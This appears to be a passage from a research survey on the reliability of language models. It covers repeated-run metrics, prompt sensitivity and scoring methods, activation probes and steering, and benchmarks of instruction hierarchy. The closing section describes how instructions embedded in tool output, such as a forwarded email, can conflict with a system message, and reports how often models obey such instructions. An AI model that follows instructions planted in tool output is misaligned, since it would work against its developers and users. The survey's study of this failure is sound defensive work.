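*GSM-Symbolic* found that adding irrelevant clauses lowered average accuracy. In the 2026 rerun, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points after a strict judge removed the ambiguous clauses. For the three models in that rerun, ambiguity therefore explains the drop better than an inability to ignore an irrelevant number.

Trick questions have become a weaker test of leading models. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions, many of them worded to mislead, on which nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. Its website used to state that this was higher than every tested model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but its maintainers have since struck out that statement. These averages reveal little about how often answers flip, since a two-point drop could come from losing two correct answers in every hundred,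 or from losing ten and gaining eight.

### Right at least once, or right every time

Repeated runs can be summarised in two very different ways. The measure pass@k is the chance of at least one right answer in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that all k answers are right. For a single question on which the model succeeds with probability p, and with independent tries:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

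A model with a 90% chance of solving each question in a set has, over four independent tries, a 99.99% chance of solving a given question at least once (pass@4) and a 65.6% chance of solving it every time (pass^4). A model that always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest has the same average accuracy, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. The gap between the two measures indicates whether a model's errors are spread thinly over many questions or concentrated on a few.

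*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to questions that most people find easy. Google researchers wrote its 544 prompts, some of which include images. In one, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. To pass a family under the strict measure, family pass^4, a model must answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of 16 right answers.

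The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the at-least-once measure. On the stricter family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in first place to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in fifth. Outside the top five, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weakest model passed only 18.6% of families on pass^4, but nearly all of them on pass@4.

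Astra gave 16 right answers in a row for 92.4% of families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, matching its single-try accuracy, it would have done so for only about 70%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families, roughly ten out of 136. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols.

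These percentages do not apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that earlier models had failed. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if reviewers agreed that failing it would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but it excludes the many easy questions that all five models answered correctly on every try.

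People might not score 100% either. At least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' average. Someone who made errors at random at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, which would make the true figure higher. Even so, a model that fails some families is not necessarily less dependable than a person.

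### Does the model change its answer, or does the scorer miss it?

A longer-running dispute concerns how much a model's answers change when a prompt asks for the same thing in different words or a different layout. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2024 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites this result in a survey of such work. It also cites a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which rewording the prompts changed the models' ranking, and another in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) found smaller effects in *SCORE*. Rewording moved accuracy on MMLU-Pro by up to 10%, and reordering the answer choices on another benchmark moved it by up to 6.1%.

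Such figures depend on how the scoring program recognises a right answer. A common method, answer matching, searches the response for a set string. If the string is "(B)" and the model writes out the text of option B instead, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Another method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and counts the most probable one as its choice, without using a written answer. This can misrepresent a model that would normally start with "The answer is". A third method gives the question, the correct answer and the response to a second language model, called a judge model, which decides whether the two answers mean the same.

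*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on seven models and six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model scored written answers to the same questions, the standard deviation was half a point. The way a program matches answers also affects stability. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

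The ranking of models also became steadier, but less so on harder questions. Hua and colleagues measured how well the ranking under one template matched the ranking under another, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rose from 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring to 0.92 with a judge. On GPQA, which is harder, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Their headline figure for GPQA with a judge is 0.90, but that includes three more models from OpenAI and Google. Adding models that differ widely in ability makes any ranking look more stable, so a tester would still have trouble choosing between the four open models.

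Hua and colleagues then had people grade 600 answers for each benchmark, from 50 questions under all 12 templates. The human grades closely matched the judge's. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under every template or wrong under every template. For the other 27%, at least one template changed the outcome, and on GPQA the share was 48%. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain these changes. Hua and colleagues nonetheless conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness.

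The 27% figure reflects a strict standard, since a question counts as changed if even one template in 12 gives a different result. Still, it fits the pattern Zhang and colleagues found with pseudo-words. Better scoring shows that a model's average accuracy is much steadier than the early studies suggested, but its individual answers are less steady than that average.

Judge models also make mistakes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two responses, 50 times for each pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. The task was deliberately hard, since the judges gave both sets of responses average scores of over nine out of ten. Deciding whether a response matches a known answer is easier, and Hua and colleagues' human grades suggest that judges do it well.

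### What remains of prompt sensitivity

Strict scoring is sometimes justified. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests and five rewritten versions of each. When the original asked for a bare label or a single choice, the rewritten versions often produced conversational prose. Only about 22% of the responses to these rewritten versions contained the correct label anywhere, even though the models ran at temperature zero. A judge model might find the right answer in some of the prose, but a program that expects only the word "positive" would fail. The extent to which this is the models' failure depends on whether the rewritten requests asked for a bare label as clearly as the originals did.

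Faulty paraphrases may account for some of the remaining variation. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators checked paraphrases written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They accepted between 33% and 92%, depending on the model and the type of paraphrase. One rejected paraphrase changed "stayed behind" to "lingered behind" and "calm" to "pacify".

In the largest recent study of wording, *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variants. Prompts with higher average scores also gave less variable results. These prompts tended to use the technical terms of the subject and to state explicitly what the model should do. A program that rewrote prompts this way reduced the variation in performance on coding tasks by up to 40.7%.

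Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a score with a maximum has less room to vary near the top. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and 0.0475 when it succeeds 95% of the time. A prompt that raises accuracy in this range will therefore reduce variation even if it does nothing else for stability. This hardly matters to someone writing a prompt, since both changes are welcome, but it does matter to anyone who wants to treat stability as a separate property of the model.

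Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. Liang (2026), in *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity*, a summary of the 132,000-variant study, reports that larger models were more sensitive and calls this counterintuitive. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity fell as models in the same series grew larger. It also fell when the prompt included a worked example, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than their base models. With pseudo-words, though, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions were less stable. WTD was 24.5 for the base model gemma-4-12B and 40.7 for its instruction-tuned version, though the tuned version was far more accurate. These studies changed different things about the prompts and measured sensitivity differently, so their results may not conflict,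 but none supports a general rule about size or training.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should worry less about consistency because it improves as models master a task. The study ran nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that varied details such as wording, temperature and stray characters. An example counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

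They also compared the models with a random baseline, in which every answer has the same chance of being right. All the models were far more consistent than this baseline, but it is easy to beat because real questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solved 96 of 100 questions and always gave the same wrong answer to the other four would be perfectly consistent, whereas the baseline for 96% accuracy is about 38% (0.96²⁴).

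The overall trend also had exceptions. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored one point apart, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. The study tested no closed models and made only mild changes to the prompts.

On the easiest dataset, which asks models to judge whether film reviews are positive or negative, models scored 95% to 97% on performance and 81% to 94% on consistency. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam had almost the same combination of scores. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues take such figures as a sign that models are ready for use on tasks they have mastered, while Kelly and colleagues see a serious shortfall in reliability. The acceptable level of consistency depends on the use. Changing the verdict on one in ten film reviews may be harmless, but a program that takes hundreds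 of steps without supervision would need far greater consistency at every step.

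## Reading a model's internal state during a failure

When a model answers 92 although the baker has made 72 rolls, accuracy and flip rates can't show whether the model ever computed 72. Researchers with access to the activations can search them for the right answer or for signs of a coming failure. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, and the logit lens can show which words an intermediate layer ranks highest. Researchers have to change a state, by patching or steering, to find out whether it affects the output. Attribution graphs show a possible route through the network from prompt to answer.

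### Training a probe

To train a probe, a tester runs the model on many prompts and saves the activations at one layer and one token position, often the last token of the prompt. Each prompt gets a label, which might record whether the model went on to answer wrongly, which of two conflicting instructions it followed, whether the question lacked a necessary fact, or how long the answer was. For a yes-or-no label, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

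p(failure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b so that prompts on which the model failed get high probabilities and the others get low ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and w·h measures how far a state lies along it.

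Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. A probe with that many weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly even if their labels are meaningless, so testers score it on prompts kept out of training. All versions of a problem have to go on the same side of this split, or the probe may just be matching problems from its training set.

Plain accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. If a model fails on 10% of prompts, a probe that never predicts failure is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so this useless probe scores 50%.

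### Why 90% may mean very little

A tester might have 1,000 problems like the baker's, half of which include an irrelevant sentence about a relative who also bakes. The model fails 425 of the 500 problems with that sentence and 75 of the 500 without it. A probe trained on separate problems predicts the outcome correctly for 900 of the 1,000, or 90%. Because the model fails exactly half the problems, the probe's balanced accuracy is also 90%.

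The probe could reach 85% accuracy just by detecting whether a problem mentions a relative, because the network computes its activations from the words of the prompt. A classifier that receives only those words could learn to predict failure whenever a relative appears, and it would be right about 425 problems with a relative and 425 without, which is also 85%. Only the other five points of the probe's accuracy might reflect something about the model's own processing, and even those could come from other clues in the wording, such as larger numbers.

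A five-point lead is also easy to get by luck, since it would amount to five problems in a test of 100. Testers often train a separate probe at every layer and report the best, which makes a lucky lead more likely. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the best of 29 layers with the best of four text-based classifiers, and warns that this gives the probe a slight advantage even if the activations add nothing.

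How well a question's wording predicts whether a model will answer correctly depends on the task. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a classifier that made this prediction from the question alone. Its AUROC was 0.74 on a set of hard reasoning tasks but only 0.53 on medical questions. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes outperformed this classifier on every task.

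But a better text classifier may close the gap. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on the model's activations predicted whether an answer would be correct before the model stated it, with an AUROC of 0.758. Across different questions, however, the activations did not outperform every classifier that used the visible text, and a fine-tuned language model did better than the simpler text baselines.

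### Shuffled labels and new kinds of prompt

A tester can check a probe by training a second one on labels that carry no information. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control differs from real language in other ways. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label.

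In the baking example, a probe trained on randomly shuffled outcomes would score about 50% on new problems, so the real probe's selectivity would be 40 points. This rules out a faulty experiment in which any labels would give a high score. But it doesn't rule out that the real probe is only detecting the wording, because shuffling also breaks the link between relatives and failure. A better control shuffles the outcomes separately among problems that mention a relative and among those that don't. The control probe can then still learn the link, so it scores about 85% and the selectivity drops to five points.

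*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this kind of control. Its probes predicted which internal states would lead to success. A state's position alone could help predict this, so the control shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

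A probe that only recognises words is less likely to pass a test on a different kind of prompt from the one it was trained on. For example, the tester could train the probe on problems about relatives and test it on problems with misspellings. If its accuracy fell to 50%, that would suggest it had learned to spot relatives. If it still scored 80% while the word classifier fell to 50%, that would be good evidence that the probe detects a more general sign of failure. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes a related test of probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probes were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text-based classifiers.

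If a model fails on only some runs of the same prompt, the prompt's wording can't explain the difference. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) ran 61 prompts repeatedly on a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of them, some runs gave a factual answer and others a false one, and the runs diverged at the first generated token. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so a probe there can't predict which runs will fail. A later probe can, but by then the visible text differs too.

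### Physics problems with an irrelevant detail

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) carried out many of these checks on a real probe. In one problem, Qwen2.5-7B had to calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the problem also included the laboratory's floor area. The model correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it assigned to that answer was almost two-thirds lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

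They built 155 families of four such prompts and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the probability of the correct answer by at least 39%. Of the 140 families in the main test, 70 were sensitive for Qwen and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest drops came when an irrelevant number was close to the correct answer, such as a torque of 6.9 beside a correct answer of 6.928.

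A probe predicted which families would be sensitive for Qwen with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the prompt's words. But a classifier that used the model's uncertainty about its next token scored 0.727, and the difference between that and the probe's score could easily be due to chance. The probe's score was also the highest among 28 layers.

The test families were absent from training, but 71% of them shared a template type with a training family. Mishra and colleagues therefore also left whole areas of physics, such as thermodynamics, out of training. The AUROC in that test was 0.750, which was statistically indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels, so the probe may not work on unfamiliar areas of physics.

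### Reading words from intermediate layers

A language model ends its computation by turning the last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same step to an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there:

scores at layer ℓ = U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and U is the matrix that converts activations into token scores. In the baker's problem, the lens might show "72" as the top-scoring token in the middle layers and "92" overtaking it near the end. This would suggest that the model had computed the right answer and then replaced it. If "72" never appeared, the tester would learn less, because earlier layers may hold the number in a form that U can't decode. A variant called the tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a separate translation for each layer.

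*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) uses a different method to give a similar layer-by-layer account of a wrong answer. The prompt describes seeing a bass at a concert and asks whether the bass is a fish, and the model, Olmo 2, answers yes. The analysis marks the layer where a prediction first appears, the layer where the wrong meaning takes over, and a "commitment layer" after which the error is supposed to be irreversible. Irreversibility is a causal claim, so testing it requires changing the activations at that layer and checking whether the answer can still be corrected.

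### Changing the activations

Probes and the logit lens can find information in a model's activations, but they cannot show that the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, therefore recommends using probes to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

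In activation patching, the tester saves part of the network's state from one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. In the baker problem, the saved state could come from the version without the brother. If inserting it into the run with the brother changes the answer from 92 to 72, that part of the state affects the result. The tester has to choose a layer, a component and a token position, so if a patch doesn't change the answer, the relevant information may just have been somewhere else.

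The tester can also remove what the probe detects. Amnesic probing subtracts the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the model fails less often after this change, the information probably contributed to the failures. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy that the subtraction missed.

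Steering adds a chosen direction v to the state:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In the baking example, v could be the direction from the average state before a failure to the average state before a success. If adding v cuts the failure rate on problems with relatives from 85% to 40%, and random directions of the same length have no effect, that is much better evidence than the probe's 90%. The direction could still work in some general way, such as by making the model more careful, so the tester should also check its effect on other tasks.

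Strong steering can push a model's activations into states that no prompt would produce, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about ordinary failures. In experiments on conflicting instructions, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports one steering setting that turned 98.3% of responses into repetitive loops. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes had little effect.

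Mishra and colleagues obtained clearer results by disabling four attention heads, which are units that carry information from one token to another. In 20 families on which Qwen was strongly sensitive, this removed an average of 97% of the drop in probability, with each family's correction capped at 100%. Random changes of the same size removed 2%, and disabling heads at another layer removed 37%. Accuracy on 40 other families changed little, from 70.0% to 71.3%.

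These heads contribute to the problem in Qwen, but the change often left the model more confident with the distracting number than without it. Adding the probe's direction to stable families made only 37% of them sensitive, even at twice its usual strength, so the probe had captured only part of the cause. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

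### Attribution graphs and rude prompts

Researchers build attribution graphs from features, which are easier to interpret than individual activations. They obtain these features by training transcoders, which replace parts of the network and produce nearly the same output with only a few features active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable word or idea. A program then estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. For the baker, the graph might link "20 loaves" to a feature for addition, and that feature to 92. The graph describes the replacement network, so the tester still has to confirm these links by switching off features in the original model.

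Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Toxic HallucinAItions*, used attribution graphs to study the tone of a prompt. They took 900 questions on school science, arithmetic and academic subjects and added one word to the end of each. The words were polite ("please"), random ("banana"), or negative, ranging from mild ("annoying") to obscene. The models had to answer with a single token, and the software always picked the most probable one. The figures below come from the study's revised version, *Prompt PerturbAItions*, and give the percentage change from each model's accuracy on the original questions.

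| Model | Polite | Random | Mildly toxic | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −2.2 | −6.9 | −2.8 | −4.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +1.5 | −22.3 | +0.9 | −20.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −18.6 | −35.7 | −34.8 | −36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −4.5 | −25.0 | −6.0 | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.6 | −10.2 | −12.1 | −9.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −14.2 | −12.6 | −3.1 | −8.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +6.0 | −10.0 | +3.5 | +6.5 |

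Random words lowered accuracy more than highly toxic ones in six of the seven models, and polite words lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy more than obscenities did. Rudeness therefore can't be the main explanation, although accuracy fell as toxicity rose in four of the models. Some effects also look larger than they are because the falls are percentages of each model's original accuracy. Gemma-2-2B answered only about a quarter of the original questions correctly, so its 36% fall was about nine percentage points.

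The single-token answer matters even more. When the models could answer freely, GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 75.3% with highly toxic words. Across all models and types of word, only four of 35 comparisons with the original questions were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. A stray word just before the answer seems to be a problem mainly when the model must answer in one token, which is an unusual format.

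Shimgekar and colleagues made attribution graphs for three small open models. They called features "core" if their activation changed least across the different added words, and "variant" if it changed most. On the science questions, adding highly toxic words raised the average activation of variant features from 0.051 to 0.134 and lowered that of core features from 0.280 to 0.172. The researchers suggest that the added words may divert computation from stable reasoning.

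A simpler explanation is that much of the increase may just reflect the added word. A feature that responds to "banana" is inactive in the original question and active when someone adds the word, so it will probably count as variant. In the examples that Shimgekar and colleagues list, the most active features for each type of word do respond to words like "please", "banana" and "idiot". Polite words also lowered core activation by 40%, about as much as highly toxic words did, although the effect of polite words was not statistically significant.

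Variant features were selected by how much their activation changed, so a large change in activation was almost guaranteed. A fairer test is influence, a feature's estimated contribution to the answer. Averaged over all the questions, influence differed only slightly between groups, changing by 49% for variant features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 40% for core ones. The replacement networks' accuracy stayed within 4.7 points of the originals', but nobody switched off the variant features to see whether the correct answers came back.

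### Correct answers with a changed internal state

In the S3E study, *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026) looked for the opposite case, in which the answer stays right but the internal state changes. They tested five small open models that process both images and text. They gave each model an image with two captions and asked it to choose the one that matched. The false caption changed an object, a property, a relation or the order of the words; for example, it might mention a cat when the picture showed a dog. The test used 11,522 false captions for 7,838 images, and they presented each pair of captions in both orders. They kept only the cases in which the model chose correctly both times.

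They recorded the state just before the answer and compared it with a reference state for the true caption:

distance = 1 − cos(h, h_true)

The distance is zero when two states point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. As a control, they replaced the false caption with a reworded version that was still true. They also tried a caption from an unrelated image. The last two columns of the table show how much further the false caption moved the state than each alternative did.

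| Model | Correct in both orders | Distance with false caption | Excess over rewording | Excess over unrelated caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 83.8% | 0.025 | +0.019 | −0.016 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 80.1% | 0.133 | +0.068 | −0.015 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 83.9% | 0.266 | +0.129 | +0.030 |
| Gemma3-4B | 78.7% | 0.010 | +0.009 | −0.002 |
| InternVL3-2B | 84.9% | 0.041 | +0.038 | −0.040 |

In every model, false captions moved the internal state more than rewordings did. Confidence explains part of this in InternVL3-2B, where adjusting for confidence and shared words reduced the extra movement from 0.038 to 0.011. In the other four models, most or all of the extra movement remained after the adjustment.

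The result does not show that the models were close to failing. A model has to represent a false caption differently from a true one in order to reject it. With a reworded caption, both options are true, so we would expect a smaller change from a model that works well. Unrelated captions, which are presumably even easier to reject, moved the state further than false ones in four of the five models. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the distance may reflect a normal ability to tell captions apart, and they advise against using it to measure reliability.

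They also tried steering. In Qwen3VL-4B, pushing the internal state at layers 26 to 28 along a direction associated with false captions changed 47% to 49% of the answers, while a random direction changed none. But at layer 24, where they had measured the distances in the table, the false-caption direction changed only 3.3%. To show that a large distance is a sign of weakness, a study would have to find that cases with large distances fail more often when the question or image changes slightly.

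### Closed models and written reasoning

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which the companies behind closed models rarely give to outsiders. Shimgekar and colleagues could test GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash only through their outputs, and Zhao and colleagues left closed models out. The internal evidence therefore comes from fairly small open models, and a mechanism found in one of them may not exist in a leading model. Even among open models, disabling attention heads worked in Qwen but not in Llama.

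For a closed model, the closest substitute for its internal state is often a written reasoning trace. But Mishra and colleagues cite several studies in which the written reasoning left out what drove the answer, including some with models trained to reason. In their own experiment, a classifier that read Qwen's written reasoning predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.599, compared with 0.651 using only the words of the prompt.

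A tester can still experiment on a trace if the software allows editing. If the trace contains "6 × 12 = 72", the tester can change the result to 75 and let the model continue. An answer of 75 would show that the model uses the written step. If the answer is still 72, the model may have corrected the error or computed the answer without relying on the written step.

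## When instructions conflict

Conflicting instructions made all four of Golsefid's models collapse, but that test had no rule about which instruction should take priority. Many applications have such a rule. For example, if a developer's system message requires every answer to be in English and a user asks for French, the model should answer in English under the instruction hierarchy.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, rank four sources of instructions. The system message comes first, then the user, then the earlier conversation, and last the output of tools such as a search engine or an email program. To apply the ranking, a model has to work out which messages contain instructions, and this can depend on context. Suppose a tool returns an email that asks when a company's next product will come out. The question is information to report if the user wanted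 a summary of new emails, but a request to act on if the user wanted replies. In the second case, it may conflict with a system message that forbids sharing project details. Once the model has identified the instructions, it should drop any that conflict with a higher-ranked one and follow the rest. The ranking can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same source.

Models vary widely in how reliably they follow the higher-priority instruction. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance rates from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, they followed the system message over the user 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over instructions in tool output only 69.6% of the time.

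### Separating priority from ability

A model that breaks a rule in the system message may have given priority to the wrong instruction, or it may have been unable to follow the right one. Balp-Straffon and colleagues separated these explanations with 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as English or Spanish, past or present tense, and plain text or JSON (a structured data format). A program checks which constraint each response satisfies, so the test needs no judge model. Each pair appears under four conditions:

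- A: one constraint is in the system message, and the user's message contains only a task.
- B: one constraint is in the user's message, and there is no system message.
- C: the system message contains one constraint and the user's message contains the other.
- D: both constraints are in a single user message.

Conditions A and B measure whether a model can follow a constraint when nothing contradicts it. All eight models did so at least 94% of the time, so few of their failures in condition C can be due to inability.

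The System Compliance Rate (SCR), measured in Condition C, is the proportion of responses that satisfy the system message's constraint and not the user's. Each pair of constraints is tested twice, with the constraints swapped between the two messages, because models tend to favor some constraints regardless of which message contains them. For example, a model that always answers in English would have an SCR of 1 when the system message asks for English and the user asks for Spanish, and 0 when the requests are swapped. Its average of 0.5 would correctly show that neither message had more influence.

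SCR alone can't show whether the system role has any effect, because the system message also comes first. Condition D therefore puts the same two constraints in one user message and records how often the model follows the first. The System Authority Delta (SAD) is the difference between the two rates:

SAD = SCR − D_first

For this calculation, SCR includes only prompts that state the constraints without added emphasis.

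Suppose a model gets 100 prompts in condition C and follows the system message in 30, the user message in 65 and neither in 5. Its SCR is 0.30. If it follows the first constraint in 50 of 100 prompts in condition D, its SAD is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, so it was less likely to follow the constraint when it came from the system message. Now suppose a second model has an SCR of 0.60 and follows the first constraint in 60 of 100 prompts in condition D. Its SCR is twice the first model's, but its SAD is zero, so the system role appears to add nothing.

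Condition C also varied the emphasis of each message, in 25 combinations. The average SCR across these combinations ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96 for the most compliant model. The SADs fall into three groups. The last column of the table shows how often responses in condition C commented on the conflict.

| Model | SAD | Effect of the system role | Comments on the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
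| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | Positive | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | Positive | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | Positive | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | Little or none | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | Little or none | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | Negative | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | Negative | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | Negative | 5.9% |

The result for Gemma-3-27B is a useful check on the measure. The model's input format has no separate system role and adds the developer's text to the user's message, so conditions C and D are almost the same prompt and SAD should be close to zero.

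### Role or position

The negative scores are harder to interpret because conditions C and D differ in more than the role. Condition C splits the constraints between two messages, while condition D puts them in one. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied such features separately in 26 configurations of 14 open models, most of them run both with and without reasoning. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either line. When the same lines were in two non-system messages, the first line's share dropped by 20 to 61 percentage points.

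A drop of that size could account for all three negative SADs. This is only a possibility, because Laddha and colleagues did not test the Llama models or Qwen2.5, but what Balp-Straffon and colleagues call "anti-hierarchy" in these models may be the effect of a message boundary. Putting the two constraints in two consecutive user messages would be a better control. The positive scores may likewise understate the effect of the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, which both studies tested, splitting the lines cut the first line's share from 76% to 53%, yet the model's SAD was +0.20.

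OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to follow the hierarchy. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, they were the only models that followed a policy at the start of the developer's message more often than later lines that conflicted with it. Excluding replies in which the model followed neither instruction, often by taking no action, gpt-oss-20b followed the policy 63% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 76%. With those replies included, the figures were 35% and 51%.

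In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 configurations followed a policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points. The software also puts its tool descriptions in the system or developer message, which may interfere with the policy there. Formatting tasks, which had no such tools, did not show this disadvantage.

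### Inside Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, to look for any sign of a choice between the two instructions before it generated anything. The best probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only prompt features (the pair of constraints, which way round they were, and the style of each message) scored 0.80. With shuffled labels, the probe scored about 0.50. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.95 and 0.93, 20 and 16 points above the classifiers that used prompt features.

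The 17-point gap in Llama probably overstates what the activations add. The simpler classifier gives each feature its own weight, so it can learn that the system message wins more often with some pairs than with others, but not that the model tends to produce bulleted lists over numbered ones whichever message each instruction is in. A stricter baseline would be a table of which instruction usually wins in each pair, with a separate entry for each placement of the two instructions.

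*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind for prompts that contain two conflicting "skills", which are files of instructions for an AI agent. When one skill took over the output, guessing the usual winner for that pair and order was right 96% to 99% of the time on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A probe could therefore improve very little on this baseline for pairs it had already seen.

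The probes also worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of conflict. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained some probes on one category of constraint and tested them on another. These probes' balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than guessing, and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b. The probes may therefore be detecting many separate preferences rather than a general decision about which message to obey.

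Balp-Straffon and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B on four pairs of constraints: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained a probe for each pair at layer 12 and averaged the four directions. Adding this average to the activations raised SCR from 0.132 to 0.530, counting only coherent responses. At a slightly lower strength, adding the average gave an SCR of 0.395, while adding each direction on its own gave between 0.11 and 0.26. They tested each pair both ways round, and in two of the eight cases compliance stayed near the bottom of the scale.

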